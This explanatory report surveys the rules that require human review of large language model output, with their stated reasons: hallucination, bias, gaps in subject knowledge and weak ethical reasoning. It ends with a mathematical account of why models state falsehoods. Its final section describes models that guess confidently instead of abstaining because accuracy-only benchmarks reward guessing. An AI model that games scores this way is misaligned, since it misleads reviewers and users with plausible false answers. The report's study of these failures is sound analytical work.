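# Shortcomings of large language models cited for mandatory human review, and the evidence for each

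## What human review means and the four shortcomings cited for it

A large language model, or model for short, is a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text in reply to a request. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are the best-known products built on these models, and people use them to draft letters, summarise files, write computer code and answer questions about law or medicine. Human review means that a person checks what a model produces, and can change or reject it, before anyone uses or acts on it. Courts, regulators, governments, scientific journals and AI companies now require it for many purposes.

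They cite four shortcomings: models state falsehoods, repeat social bias, lack subject knowledge and reason poorly about ethics. The UK Government's *Artificial Intelligence Playbook* (2025) for civil servants lists limitations of AI similar to each of these. The match is loosest for ethics, where the playbook refers more broadly to a lack of "critical thinking, personal experience and judgement".

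### How a model produces text

A language model computes a probability for each token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next in a text. The software picks one of the likely candidates, adds it to the text and repeats the step until the reply is complete. No step in this process looks up facts, so when an answer is right, it is because training made the right words probable.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of research on general-purpose AI, describes how models are trained in stages. In pretraining, developers run an enormous amount of text through the model, much of it from the internet, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, whenever the model predicts the text wrongly. This takes weeks or months and produces a base model, which continues a text fluently but has no particular tendency to be helpful or careful. In post-training,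 developers shape how the model answers by training it on selected examples and rewarding the replies that human raters prefer. For tasks such as mathematics, where software can check the result, they reward correct answers. They also train many recent models to write out intermediate steps before giving a final answer. Post-training can also encourage abstention, in which a model declines to answer or replies that it does not know.

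Retrieval supplies a model with documents or search results at the time of use, so it can quote a regulation that was missing from its training data. Retrieval does not change the model's weights, and the model can still misreport a document it receives. In *HalluLens*, a set of tests for false statements, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) recommend supplying extra knowledge in this way to improve accuracy, but add that someone may still have to inspect the result by hand. Readers of the evidence need to check whether researchers tested a bare model or a product with web search, because the two can behave quite differently on the same question.

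### Three arrangements of human review

In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the data protection authority for the EU's own institutions, defines human oversight as the active involvement of at least one person who monitors a system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene. The definition does not specify when the person acts. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* list "human-in-the-loop", "human-on-the-loop" and "human-in-command" approaches. Writers use these labels inconsistently, so it is safer to describe what the person does.

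A person may approve each output. In an example from the Spanish government's data portal, datos.gob.es (2026), software processes applications for social benefits by extracting data from the claimant's documents, checking the data against other records and drafting a decision. An employee then decides and signs.

Alternatively, the system acts on its own by default while a person watches and can step in. For instance, a bank's software blocks suspicious payments, and an analyst can review a block and reverse it. This suits volumes too large for staff to approve one by one.

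In another form of human review, managers decide what the system may do, set the acceptable level of risk, and later examine overall results or a sample of cases. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) suggests defining a sampling rate for decision logs, such as 10%. Such an audit can lead managers to suspend the whole system, but it usually comes too late for the person whose case went wrong.

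*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes approving from watching by what happens when the person does nothing. A required approval is a "gate", because no decision comes out without it, while a power to step in is a "switch", because the decision goes ahead unless someone uses it. The paper compares two neighbouring steps on an older scale of automation, one where the computer acts if a human approves and one where it acts unless a human vetoes within a set time. The human's role differs in kind between these steps, although the scale presents them as a small difference of degree. Delay matters less than whether the review happens before the decisions take effect. An office that holds back a day's decisions and reviews them in the evening can still stop every one of them, while an office that reads the log after the letters have gone out can only improve the next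 batch.

Human review requires a check before an output is used, so a working approval step counts. Watching outputs counts only for those the person examines and could still stop. Auditing totals does not count, although organisations often call that oversight too.

A reviewer who routinely signs off on every draft provides no oversight, as *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) points out. The EDPS adopts four conditions for effective oversight from earlier work by Sterz and colleagues: the reviewer needs a way to override the system, enough information to judge its output, the authority to overrule it, and intentions that fit the job. A reviewer who reads the machine's draft before looking at the file may also let the draft shape their judgement instead of forming it independently. Baum and Laux treat this independence of judgement as a separate dimension, because two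 reviewers with identical powers can differ on it completely. It bears on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough.

### The four shortcomings

A hallucination is a plausible false statement that a model presents as fact, such as a citation to a work that does not exist. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* gives almost the same definition. Plausible errors are harder for reviewers to spot than gibberish, because an invented citation in the correct format has no outward sign of error.

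Some hallucinations contradict the text that the user supplied, others contradict facts about the world, and an answer can do one without the other. Bang and colleagues imagine a document in which the 2024 Summer Olympics took place on Mars. If a user asks where they took place according to the document and the model answers Paris, the answer contradicts the document even though the Games really were in Paris. A summary that faithfully repeats a mistake in its source matches the document but is wrong about the world. A clerk who wants a file summarised mainly needs protection from answers that contradict the file, whereas someone asking a legal question from scratch has no document to compare the answer with and has to check it against the law.

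Researchers call output that contradicts the supplied text an intrinsic hallucination. They agree less about what counts as an extrinsic one. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) defines it as output that contradicts either the training data or external reality. Bang and colleagues count only inconsistency with the training data, so they class an outdated answer that matches that data as a factual error, not a hallucination. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) traces such disputes to three choices: what counts as the truth, how much of it the model had access to, and which source takes precedence when two conflict. Reviewers seldom know what the training data contained, so the broad definition, a plausible falsehood of any origin, is the useful one for them. However, published hallucination rates may use any of these definitions.

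Social bias is a systematic difference in how a model treats people or groups because of traits such as sex, race, age or dialect. One unkind phrase about one woman may be chance. Calling it social bias means claiming that it is part of a pattern caused by the trait.

Subject knowledge covers the facts, methods, local rules and context that a competent practitioner brings to a task. Much of it is routine detail, such as which form an office accepts or which rule lapsed last spring. The UK Government warns that models are no substitute for professional advice, especially in law and medicine, where information must be both precise and suited to the context.

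Ethical reasoning means noticing what matters morally in a situation, weighing it and reaching a defensible judgement. A failure to notice is the hardest for a reader to detect, because the text doesn't mention the problem. The Government of British Columbia's *How to review generative AI outputs* tells staff that AI cannot decide what information is appropriate, and asks them to check every output for personal or confidential details before sharing it.

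### One benefits claim, four faults

In an invented case, Ms Dunn has cut her working hours to look after her father and applies to her regional benefits office for a carer's allowance. She has 12,000 euros in savings. Her file includes a doctor's letter about her own treatment for depression, which she gave the office in confidence for its medical assessor. The office uses a model to draft a recommendation, which a caseworker must approve. A copy will go to Ms Dunn's employer, who has to confirm her hours.

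The draft recommends refusing Ms Dunn's claim. It cites a Regulation 14B, which does not exist, as requiring claimants to have provided care for twelve months. It describes her as "emotional and disorganised", but would have described a man with the same file as "under considerable pressure". It applies the neighbouring region's savings limit of 10,000 euros instead of her own region's limit of 16,000. It also mentions her depression in a document that her employer will read.

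Only the first of these is made up, and a caseworker with access to the regulations can discover that in a minute. The savings limit is a real rule, correctly quoted, but from the wrong region. Looking it up would confirm that it exists, so the caseworker has to know, or think to ask, where it applies. The sentence about depression is accurate but doesn't belong there, and fact-checking will not reveal that. The fault in the description of Ms Dunn shows only in comparison with a draft that nobody in the office has seen. A caseworker may find the wording harsh and soften it, but cannot tell from this one draft that Ms Dunn's sex was the cause.

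The categories nevertheless overlap. Regulation 14B may well have appeared because the model lacked information about the real provision and produced a plausible substitute. Bang and colleagues list missing or limited knowledge among the sources of hallucination, and say a model should abstain in such cases. A gap in subject knowledge thus often appears as a hallucination, and two studies may classify the same sentence differently.

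Small changes in the circumstances would also move a fault from one category to another. If the draft had included the words "the limit in this region is 10,000 euros", that would have been a false statement about the world. If the office had also supplied its own rulebook through retrieval, the same words would have contradicted the supplied text as well. Confidentiality is a moral duty, but it is probably also a rule that any experienced caseworker knows, and describing a woman less favourably because of her sex is both biased and unethical. The remedies are more distinct than the labels, since the right rulebook might have corrected the savings error but would not have prevented the phrase "emotional and disorganised".

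### What each kind of evidence can establish

Theory can show what follows from its assumptions for every model that meets them, including models not yet built. For example, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) analyse pretraining on idealised, error-free data in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. Ms Dunn's benefits office could learn from a proof of this type that it should expect false statements from a certain kind of model. But it would have to measure how many invented regulations appear in the output of the product it bought, after post-training and with retrieval switched on.

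A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Because every model is given the same tasks, it is good for comparing models and tracking improvement, but its score reflects performance on real work only as far as its tasks represent that work. Bang and colleagues warn that public test questions can end up in training data and that developers may tune a model to the test. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term "evaluation gap" for the way results before release often seem to overstate a system's practical usefulness. If a benchmark gives abstentions and wrong answers the same zero, its score also cannot distinguish a model that abstains when unsure from one that guesses wrong.

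A recommendation letter has no single right answer, so someone has to read the whole letter to judge it. In expert grading, a panel of practitioners marks complete answers. A caseworker on the panel could notice that a letter used the neighbouring region's savings limit, which an automatic scorer might miss. Experts are expensive, so the samples tend to be small. They also disagree with one another, and may mark more harshly if they know that a machine wrote the text. A model's error rate means little until the same panel has graded human caseworkers on the same files. The developer may have replaced the model by the time the grading is finished.

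A controlled experiment can establish a cause because the researcher changes one thing and holds the rest constant. In a paired-prompt test, the model receives two requests that differ only in one trait of a person, such as Ms Dunn's file and the same file with a man's name. A model's wording varies from run to run, so one pair proves little, but a consistent gap over many pairs shows that the trait made the difference. The test doesn't measure how large the effect would be in the office's real caseload, or whether the caseworker would have edited it out. Researchers can also test reviewers experimentally, by planting errors in drafts and counting how many the reviewers catch. This provides the most direct evidence on whether human review works, at least for the kinds of error and working conditions tested.

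Records of real use, such as court rulings, retractions and published corrections, prove that a fault occurs outside the laboratory, sometimes despite a required check, and show what harm it did. They rarely give an error rate, because nobody counts the sound drafts and unnoticed errors leave no record. They also over-represent errors that are easy to expose. An opposing lawyer can show in minutes that Regulation 14B does not exist, but a claimant whom a draft called emotional has nothing to compare the draft with. Finding many more invented citations than biased letters in these records would therefore be weak evidence that invention is the more common fault.

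## What the rules require and which shortcomings they name

### Courts and the legal profession

Courts have written the most specific rules. On 20 November 2026 the US Court of Appeals for the Tenth Circuit approved a rule on the use of AI in court filings, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. It is the first federal appeals court to adopt such a rule, according to RAPSI's *Суд США утвердил правила использования ИИ в судебных документах* (2026), a Russian legal news agency's report that draws on court materials and Reuters. Lawyers may still draft with AI, but they and people who represent themselves must certify that a human checked the filing before they submitted it. The check must establish that every cited authority exists, that quotations and citations are accurate, and that the decisions support the argument. A database search can show that a case exists, but someone has to read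 and understand the judgment to find out whether it supports the argument.

Henderson (2026), in *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule*, reports that the court may penalize a violation by treating the affected issue as waived, striking the document, or dismissing the appeal. It may also fine the filer or make them pay some of the opponent's legal fees. RAPSI adds that the court can punish the lawyer, the client or both, and can suspend a lawyer or bar them from appearing before it. A client could therefore lose an appeal over a citation that the lawyer failed to check. Both reports attribute the rule to filings that cited cases that do not exist.

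One trial judge in the Tenth Circuit already had a stricter paperwork requirement. Since 1 December 2025, *Standing Order Regarding the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Court Filings* (Wang, 2025) has required a certificate with every filing in Judge Nina Wang's Colorado courtroom, including filings written without AI. Everyone who helped draft the document must sign the certificate. If they used AI, they certify that a human reviewed any AI-drafted language for accuracy, even if a person later edited it, and that the citations refer to real authorities. The order allows the review to be done by "the filer or another human", with no particular qualification. Its sample certificate is narrower, confirming only a manual review of the cited authorities. The penalty is milder than the Tenth Circuit's. Wang may strike a filing without considering its substance, but the party can file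 a corrected one.

State courts also require verification. The Oklahoma Court of Criminal Appeals' *Order Adopting New Procedural Rule* requires "a person responsible for the document" to verify that AI-generated text is accurate. Penalties include contempt and waiver of the affected issue, so a convicted person may lose an argument for release. In Connecticut the duty covers evidence as well as citations, and Law360's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings* reports that judges there threaten sanctions that would end the case. In California, Santa Clara County Superior Court's *Rule 10 Artificial Intelligence* defines generative AI to include systems with live access to proprietary databases, so lawyers cannot assume that a specialist product with retrieval is exempt from such rules.

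The American Bar Association (ABA), the largest US lawyers' organisation, gave broader reasons in Formal Opinion 512 of July 2024. It advises that a lawyer who relies on a model's output without an appropriate degree of independent verification may breach the duty of competence. It discusses hallucinations and also warns that limited, outdated or biased training data can lead to unreliable, incomplete or discriminatory results. The amount of checking depends on the tool and the task, so a lawyer with good experience of a specialised tool may need to check less. ABA opinions are not directly binding, but state authorities that discipline lawyers often draw on them.

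In England and Wales, the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) treats human review of AI-assisted work as a matter of supervision. In June 2026, it added a short passage on AI to its existing guidance, *Effective supervision*, according to Legal Futures' *SRA rewrites supervision guidance after Mazur ruling*. Law firms must ensure that AI-assisted work receives "appropriate human review, scrutiny and professional judgement", and that an authorised individual keeps ultimate responsibility for it. The passage does not mention any specific shortcomings of the models.

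The rest of the SRA's guidance gives a better idea of what such a review involves, although it is mainly about supervising people. Supervisors should check that work is accurate and meets the client's needs, and consider any ethical issues. For high-risk work, the supervisor may need some awareness of every file. For standardised, low-risk work, a small sample may be enough, provided it includes files that the junior did not ask the supervisor to look at. In one of the SRA's fictional examples, paralegals advise house buyers from a detailed template. The developer changes its standard lease, nobody updates the template, and clients get wrong advice for more than five years. The firm is fined £15,000. The example doesn't involve AI, but the error resembles the wrong savings limit in Ms Dunn's letter. In both cases, the text was right for other circumstances and nobody checked whether it applied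 to the current ones.

The SRA did name a shortcoming two months later, when its warning notice of 17 August, *Misuse of AI* (2026), listed hallucinations in legal documents as one of the regulator's two main concerns. Under the notice, solicitors should be sure that each authority they cite is genuine and relevant, has a verifiable citation and advances their argument. Solicitors who ignore the notice risk disciplinary action and cannot defend themselves by blaming the AI. Those who failed to supervise the colleague responsible may also face action. The notice mentions bias only when summarising the SRA's older *Risk Outlook report*, which lists it among the general risks of AI.

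### Governments and EU law

For a review to be sufficient, the State of Oregon's *Human in the loop documentation* (16 June 2026) requires a responsible individual to confirm that the facts in the output are right, that it is "appropriate for use", and that they are prepared to answer for it. Before releasing the output, the reviewer should be able to say honestly, "If this is wrong, it's on me". The stated purpose is accountability, and the document names no particular fault to which models are prone.

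For low-risk internal work, reviewers in Oregon scan the output and verify the facts that would cause harm if wrong. The state tells them to look first at names, dates, amounts, thresholds, policy citations and conclusions. It usually accepts an existing step, such as signing a document or closing a ticket, as proof of review, and asks for a separate log only where that seems appropriate. This reduces paperwork, but a closed ticket doesn't show whether anyone read the text. For repetitive jobs such as converting scanned pages to text, checking a sample may be enough, so some outputs are used without anyone seeing them.

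Oregon's list would serve Ms Dunn's caseworker fairly well. It directly covers the citation of Regulation 14B and the 10,000-euro threshold, though the caseworker would still have to ask which region the threshold came from. The caseworker might also remove the sentence about depression when checking whether the text is "appropriate for use". Nothing on the list would prompt the caseworker to compare the letter with the one a man would have received. A decision on benefits would presumably count as a higher-risk use, for which Oregon asks agencies to identify the risks in more detail and write specific review requirements.

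Article 14 of the EU's 2024 AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also stay aware of automation bias, which is a weakness of the reviewer and the only weakness the article names. The article's stated aim is to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Article 26 requires organisations using such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

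Article 14 generally requires that a person be able to step in, which Baum and Laux call a switch, but not that a person approve the system's output before it is used. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching a face from a camera to a database. Two competent people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it, which makes their approval a gate. Companies that breach the duties on high-risk systems face fines of up to 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

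These duties do not apply yet. They were due to apply in August 2026, but the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which came into force on 27 July that year (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*). Stand-alone high-risk systems now have until 2 December 2027, and those embedded in products until 2 August 2028. Legislators wanted companies to have the technical standards and guidelines before the requirements took effect (Danish Standards, *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*). The Act's basic approach is unchanged, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS (*Digital Omnibus Package on Artificial Intelligence adopted*). The high-risk list includes systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits, so an EU benefits office like Ms Dunn's would probably have to comply from December 2027.

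An older European rule, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), has since 2018 given people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by law. Where a company relies on a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the decision. The article does not name any shortcomings of automated systems.

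### Health, research and AI companies

In January 2024 the World Health Organization (WHO) published guidance on large multimodal models, which can process images or sound as well as text. The guidance advises governments, developers and health services, and carries no penalty for ignoring it. It repeats the WHO's earlier principle that humans should remain in control of medical decisions. The WHO lists risks including false, inaccurate, biased and incomplete statements, and automation bias among clinicians. It also warns that clinicians who hand over decisions involving competing moral considerations to models may lose the ability to make them.

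Medical journals give similar reasons. In 2023 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose recommendations many journals follow, told authors to review and edit AI output carefully because it can sound authoritative while being incorrect, incomplete or biased. The committee also bars journals from listing a chatbot as an author, because a chatbot cannot take responsibility for the accuracy, integrity and originality of the work. The human authors must take that responsibility. The committee gives peer reviewers the same warning about authoritative-sounding errors and forbids them to upload a manuscript to a tool that cannot guarantee confidentiality.

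Some research funders go further and forbid using a model altogether. In a June 2023 notice, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) prohibited its peer reviewers from using generative AI to analyse grant applications or write critiques. The main reason is confidentiality, since a reviewer cannot know where an online tool will send or store an unpublished research plan. Checking the output afterwards would not protect confidentiality, but running the model entirely on the NIH's own computers might. Confidentiality is therefore a weaker argument against models in general than the ban suggests.

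AI companies impose review through their terms of use. Anthropic's usage policy of September 2025 has a review requirement for law, healthcare, insurance, finance, employment, housing and some other fields. When a customer's product advises members of the public or makes decisions about them in these fields, a qualified professional must review the content before it goes out. This is stricter than Judge Wang's requirement of "another human". The policy justifies the requirement by the importance of these fields to public welfare and social equity, and doesn't cite a specific weakness in Claude.

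OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 prohibit customers from automating high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas without human review, and from providing tailored legal or medical advice without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional. The reason is in OpenAI's general terms, which warn that output may be inaccurate and tell users to evaluate its accuracy and appropriateness before relying on it, with human review where appropriate. OpenAI can withdraw access from customers who break its rules, but it cannot easily check whether a doctor has read the output.

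### Which shortcomings the texts name

| Rule | Required act | Shortcomings named |
|---|---|---|
| Tenth Circuit rule, as RAPSI reports it | Certify a human check of authorities, quotations and their relevance | Falsehood |
| Wang | Certify use or non-use of AI; review AI-drafted language | Falsehood, by implication |
| Oklahoma Court of Criminal Appeals | Responsible person verifies AI text | Falsehood, by implication |
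| Connecticut rule, as Law360 reports it | Verify citations, authorities and evidence independently | Falsehood, by implication |
| ABA Formal Opinion 512 | Verify to a degree that suits the tool and task | Falsehood, bias, limited or outdated knowledge |
| SRA supervision guidance | Review output; authorised person keeps responsibility | None |
| SRA warning notice | Make sure authorities are genuine and relevant | Falsehood |
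| State of Oregon | Confirm output is correct and appropriate; stand behind it | None |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Design high-risk systems so people can oversee and override them | None |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Avoid solely automated significant decisions, with exceptions | None |
| WHO guidance | Keep humans in control of medical decisions | Falsehood, bias, incomplete output, moral judgement |
| Medical journal editors | Authors review and edit AI output | Falsehood, bias, incomplete output |
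| NIH notice | Peer reviewers do not use generative AI | None |
| Anthropic usage policy | Qualified professional reviews high-risk output | None |
| OpenAI policies and terms | Human review of high-stakes decisions; evaluate output | Falsehood |

These texts cite false output more often than any other shortcoming. Six of the fifteen state it openly, and three more imply it by demanding accurate text or real citations. Three cite bias. Lack of subject knowledge is harder to count, because only the ABA describes the problem at all directly, while the WHO and the journal editors refer to "incomplete" output. Poor ethical reasoning is cited least often. Only the WHO raises moral judgement, and its concern is partly about what happens to the clinicians.

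Falsehood is named most often partly because of who writes the rules. Seven of the fifteen texts come from courts or lawyers' bodies, which were reacting to invented citations in their own files, and none of the four court rules mentions bias. Among the other eight texts, three name falsehood and two name bias. The ranking therefore shows what has alarmed rule-makers, not how often models make each kind of error.

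Certification also works better for false statements than for bias. A lawyer can look up a case and swear that it exists, but nobody can honestly swear, from a single letter about a woman, that the model would have described a man in the same words. To address bias, a court would need to require something else, such as tests of the system before lawyers use it.

The rules often require reviewers to check more than the stated reason for review covers. Oregon's reviewers must decide whether a text is appropriate, OpenAI's terms use the same word, and the SRA tells supervisors to consider ethics. None of the three lists poor judgment of such matters as a shortcoming of models. A reviewer who takes these standards seriously would check the letter to Ms Dunn's employer for her medical details, but the text of the rules gives little guidance to do so.

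### Reasons that would survive a faultless model

Some of the reasons for human review are fault-based, meaning that they depend on how often models go wrong, and evidence about models can strengthen or weaken them. These reasons would disappear if a model never invented a case, treated everyone fairly, knew every local rule and had sound moral judgement. For example, nobody would need to check that each citation in a brief was real, and the journal editors would no longer need their warning about authoritative-sounding errors.

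Other reasons for review concern who is accountable for a decision or entitled to make it. According to the SRA's warning notice, AI has no separate legal personality, so solicitors remain accountable for their work however they prepared it. This would apply even if a model made no errors, because it would still have no licence to revoke and no money to compensate a client.

The SRA's supervision guidance gives the example of a solicitor three years after qualifying who supervises an unauthorised colleague with 20 years' experience. The colleague may well be better at the work, but the solicitor remains responsible for it and cannot delegate that responsibility. This follows a Court of Appeal decision of March 2026, which held that unauthorised staff may carry out litigation tasks for an authorised lawyer, who remains responsible for those tasks. If responsibility does not pass to a more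 skilled person, there is no obvious reason why it should pass to a more skilled program.

It is less clear that responsibility requires a check. The owner of a lift is responsible for its safety without being present for every trip, and a law firm could accept liability for a faultless model's work without reading any of it. Oregon's standard, being willing to stand behind the output, would then take very little effort to meet. Accountability by itself requires a named person with the power to correct or withdraw a decision. The argument for close reading rests mostly on the possibility of error, which the rules tend not to separate from accountability.

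A right to a human decision is more demanding, because a signature alone would not satisfy it. European data protection authorities have advised that human involvement under Article 22 must be meaningful and come from someone with the authority and competence to change the outcome. In a December 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on that score when deciding whether to offer a contract. By that reasoning, a model's recommendation to refuse Ms Dunn's allowance might count as the decision if her caseworker almost always followed such recommendations, and she would then have grounds for complaint even if the refusal was correct.

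Defenders of such a right can say that a claimant is owed a hearing from someone who understands what the refusal means to her and who belongs to a public body that voters can hold to account. The preamble to the AI Act takes this position on courts, stating that final decision-making must remain a human activity. A sceptic can reply that a claimant mainly wants the right answer quickly, and that giving her a slower human who makes more mistakes is a poor way to respect her. Measurements of model accuracy cannot settle this dispute, although they do help show how much is lost by insisting on a human.

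Responsibility can also be an argument against special AI rules. In 2023 the Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit, in New Orleans, proposed its own certificate. The Volokh Conspiracy, a law blog, reproduced the wording, which would have required a human to review and approve all AI-generated text, "including all citations and legal analysis". Lawyers objected that existing rules were adequate, and the court dropped the plan in 2024, according to RAPSI. They had a point, since a US lawyer who signs a filing already vouches for it after reasonable inquiry, and Wang notes in the order that this duty continues to apply. A certificate adds a reminder at the moment of filing and a specific false statement to punish if nobody did the check. Experiments on reviewers can test whether such reminders make people check better.

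Confidentiality fits neither group neatly. The SRA warns that a solicitor who puts client papers into a public AI tool may permanently lose legal privilege, the client's right to keep legal advice secret. The harm occurs when the solicitor submits the text, before there is any output to review, and would occur even if the model made no mistakes. It can be prevented only by restricting what people enter or using a secure system.

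The difference between these reasons will matter more as models improve. The ABA lets lawyers check less when they have good grounds to trust a tool, so the required checking can decrease as error rates fall. Anthropic's policy requires review by a qualified professional in high-risk fields however well the model performs.

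## Mathematical explanations of why models state falsehoods

How much the required checking can decrease as models improve depends partly on how far their error rates can fall. Some theorists argue that a model's error rate can never reach zero. Adam Kalai, Ofir Nachum, Santosh Vempala and Edwin Zhang make a more specific argument in a 2025 preprint, which they revised for *Nature* in 2026. They derive a minimum error rate for a base model, which has only been pretrained, and then explain why post-training leaves many of the errors in place.

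### From judging statements to producing them

Kalai and colleagues start with a simpler task than writing, which they call the "Is-It-Valid" problem. A program receives a statement, such as a person's name with a date of birth, and has to decide whether it is valid. Half the test statements are true, sampled in proportion to how often they appear in the training text. The other half are chosen at random from all the plausible false statements.

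A language model can do this task because it assigns a probability to any text. If there are a million plausible false statements, the rule is to accept a statement when the model gives it a probability above one in a million, and otherwise to reject it. The theorem connects the model's mistakes in judging statements with its mistakes in producing them:

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

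- The error rate is the probability that a statement the model generates is false.
- The misclassification rate is the share of test statements that the model gets wrong under the accept-or-reject rule.
- |V| is the number of valid statements and |E| the number of plausible errors. The fraction |V|/|E| is small when there are many ways to be wrong and few to be right.
- δ (delta) is the gap between the share of the training text that lies above the acceptance threshold and the share of the model's own output that does.

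For example, a person's birthday has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so |V|/|E| is 1/364, or about 0.003. If a model's misclassification rate is 0.10 and δ is 0.01, its error rate when generating statements is at least 0.20 − 0.003 − 0.01, or about 0.19, which is almost twice the misclassification rate.

In the proof, doubling the misclassification rate gives the share of false statements accepted plus the share of true ones rejected, because half the test statements are true and half are false. Suppose the model accepts 5% of the false statements. Each has a probability above one in |E|, so together they make up at least 5% of the model's output. Suppose the model also rejects true statements that account for 15% of the training text. If δ is small, about 15% of the model's output also lies below the threshold. Nearly all of that 15% must be false, because there are few true statements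 and each one below the threshold has a tiny probability. This brings the false share of the output to about 20%.

The result depends on δ being small, and it does not imply that every model makes errors. In *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*, their notes on a lecture by Kalai, Horokh and Rizzo (2026) check the bound against models that never err. One always replies "I don't know". Because that phrase hardly ever occurs in the training text, the model's δ is close to 1 and the bound falls to about zero. Another, a perfect copy of the training distribution, has a δ of zero, but it also classifies statements almost perfectly, so the bound again requires no errors. Building such a copy would take a prohibitive amount of data.

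Pretraining pushes δ towards zero. The training algorithm penalises a model for giving low probability to text that occurs in the training data. If 80% of the training text lies above the threshold but only 70% of the model's output does, slightly raising the probability of all text above the threshold would reduce the penalty, so a model with that gap is not fully trained. Researchers call the match between the two shares a form of calibration. OpenAI's tests of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions fit this account, because the base model was well calibrated and reinforcement learning in post-training made it less so.

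*Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes calibration in the sense of matching a given distribution from calibration in the sense of having confidence that reflects whether the model is right. A small δ concerns only the match with the training text, so it doesn't justify trusting the model when it sounds sure.

### Facts that appear once in training

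The bound is useful only if we can tell when misclassification will be high. Spelling follows patterns, so a model trained on enough text learns to recognise misspellings that were not in that text, but a person's name does not help predict their birthday. A model can be relied on for facts like birthdays only if they appeared in its training text, and it is hard to estimate how many are missing.

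Alan Turing devised a way to estimate how much a sample leaves out. If a fifth of the items in a large random sample have turned up exactly once, about a fifth of the next draws will probably be items that the sample doesn't contain. Kalai and colleagues apply this estimate to training data. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, they expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The facts seen once are used to estimate the share that was never seen, so even a calibrated model that remembered everything in its training data would have the same minimum error rate.

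The full theorem holds with at least 99% probability and subtracts corrections that shrink as the training data grows. For a once-seen share of 20%, the guaranteed minimum error rate is about 18%, less δ, with 100 million training examples, but below 8% with one million. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated model whose error rate is barely higher than the once-seen share, so no better proof could raise the minimum by much.

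This explains why models do well on famous subjects and badly on obscure ones. Einstein's birthday appears many times in the training text, while a private person's may appear only in an obituary. The savings limit in Ms Dunn's region is also an arbitrary number that probably few web pages mention. This gives some theoretical support to Oregon's advice to start by verifying details such as names, dates and amounts, though a reviewer could reasonably spend less time on the well-known ones.

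*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (Miao and Kearns, 2025) provides some experimental support. In its controlled simulations, the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly with the share of facts seen only once in training. When Miao and Kearns deliberately worsened calibration by giving extra weight to about 6% of the training examples, the hallucination rate halved in some cases. Both results match the bound's predictions, although the simulations leave out most of what happens to a commercial model.

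More training data may not stop models from stating falsehoods. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, study how likely a model is to produce statements absent from its training data, which they call innovation. They prove that a model that innovates will also hallucinate with high probability, and that more training text alone cannot prevent this. However, the proof assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, so the model cannot infer one fact from others. This assumption is fair for birthdays but poor for arithmetic, since a model can correctly answer a sum it has never seen.

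Some errors are unrelated to rarity. When Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", its answers across ten trials were "two" or "three". Models process chunks of words instead of letters, which makes counting letters hard. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out intermediate steps, spelled the word letter by letter and reliably found the single D. A better model can eliminate this type of error, but no model can work out a stranger's birthday by reasoning.

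### How grading by accuracy rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of grading models makes it harder for post-training to remove a base model's errors. Suppose two models take a test of 100 questions. Model A gets 60 right and 10 wrong, and abstains on the other 30. Model B gives the same 70 answers but guesses on the remaining 30 and gets 6 of those right, for a total of 66 right and 34 wrong.

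Model B is more accurate, with 66 right answers to Model A's 60, but it also gave 34 wrong answers to A's 10. If each wrong answer loses 3 points, A scores 60 − 30 = 30 and B scores 66 − 102 = −36. A scores higher under any penalty above a quarter of a point, because B gave only 6 more right answers than A but 24 more wrong ones. In 2025, Kalai and colleagues reported a similar pattern for two OpenAI models, which had accuracy rates of 24% and 22% on one test but error rates of 75% and 26%.

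When an abstention and an error both score zero, guessing is the better choice if it has any chance of being right. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but its scoring guide suggested that an abstention might still score lower than a fair answer containing a hallucination.

The proof that guessing raises a model's expected score under right-or-wrong grading is trivial, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, and it does not show that grading causes hallucination. A published benchmark score doesn't change a model's weights. It can affect hallucination only if developers select and train models to score well, which is plausible but is a claim about companies that can't be proved mathematically. The connection is more direct when developers use right-or-wrong scoring as the reward in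 post-training, because training then adjusts the weights to increase that reward.

An office choosing a model should ask the supplier for error and abstention rates as well as accuracy. Even A's answers need review, since 10 of the 70 are false and nothing marks which ones.

### Stating the penalty in the question

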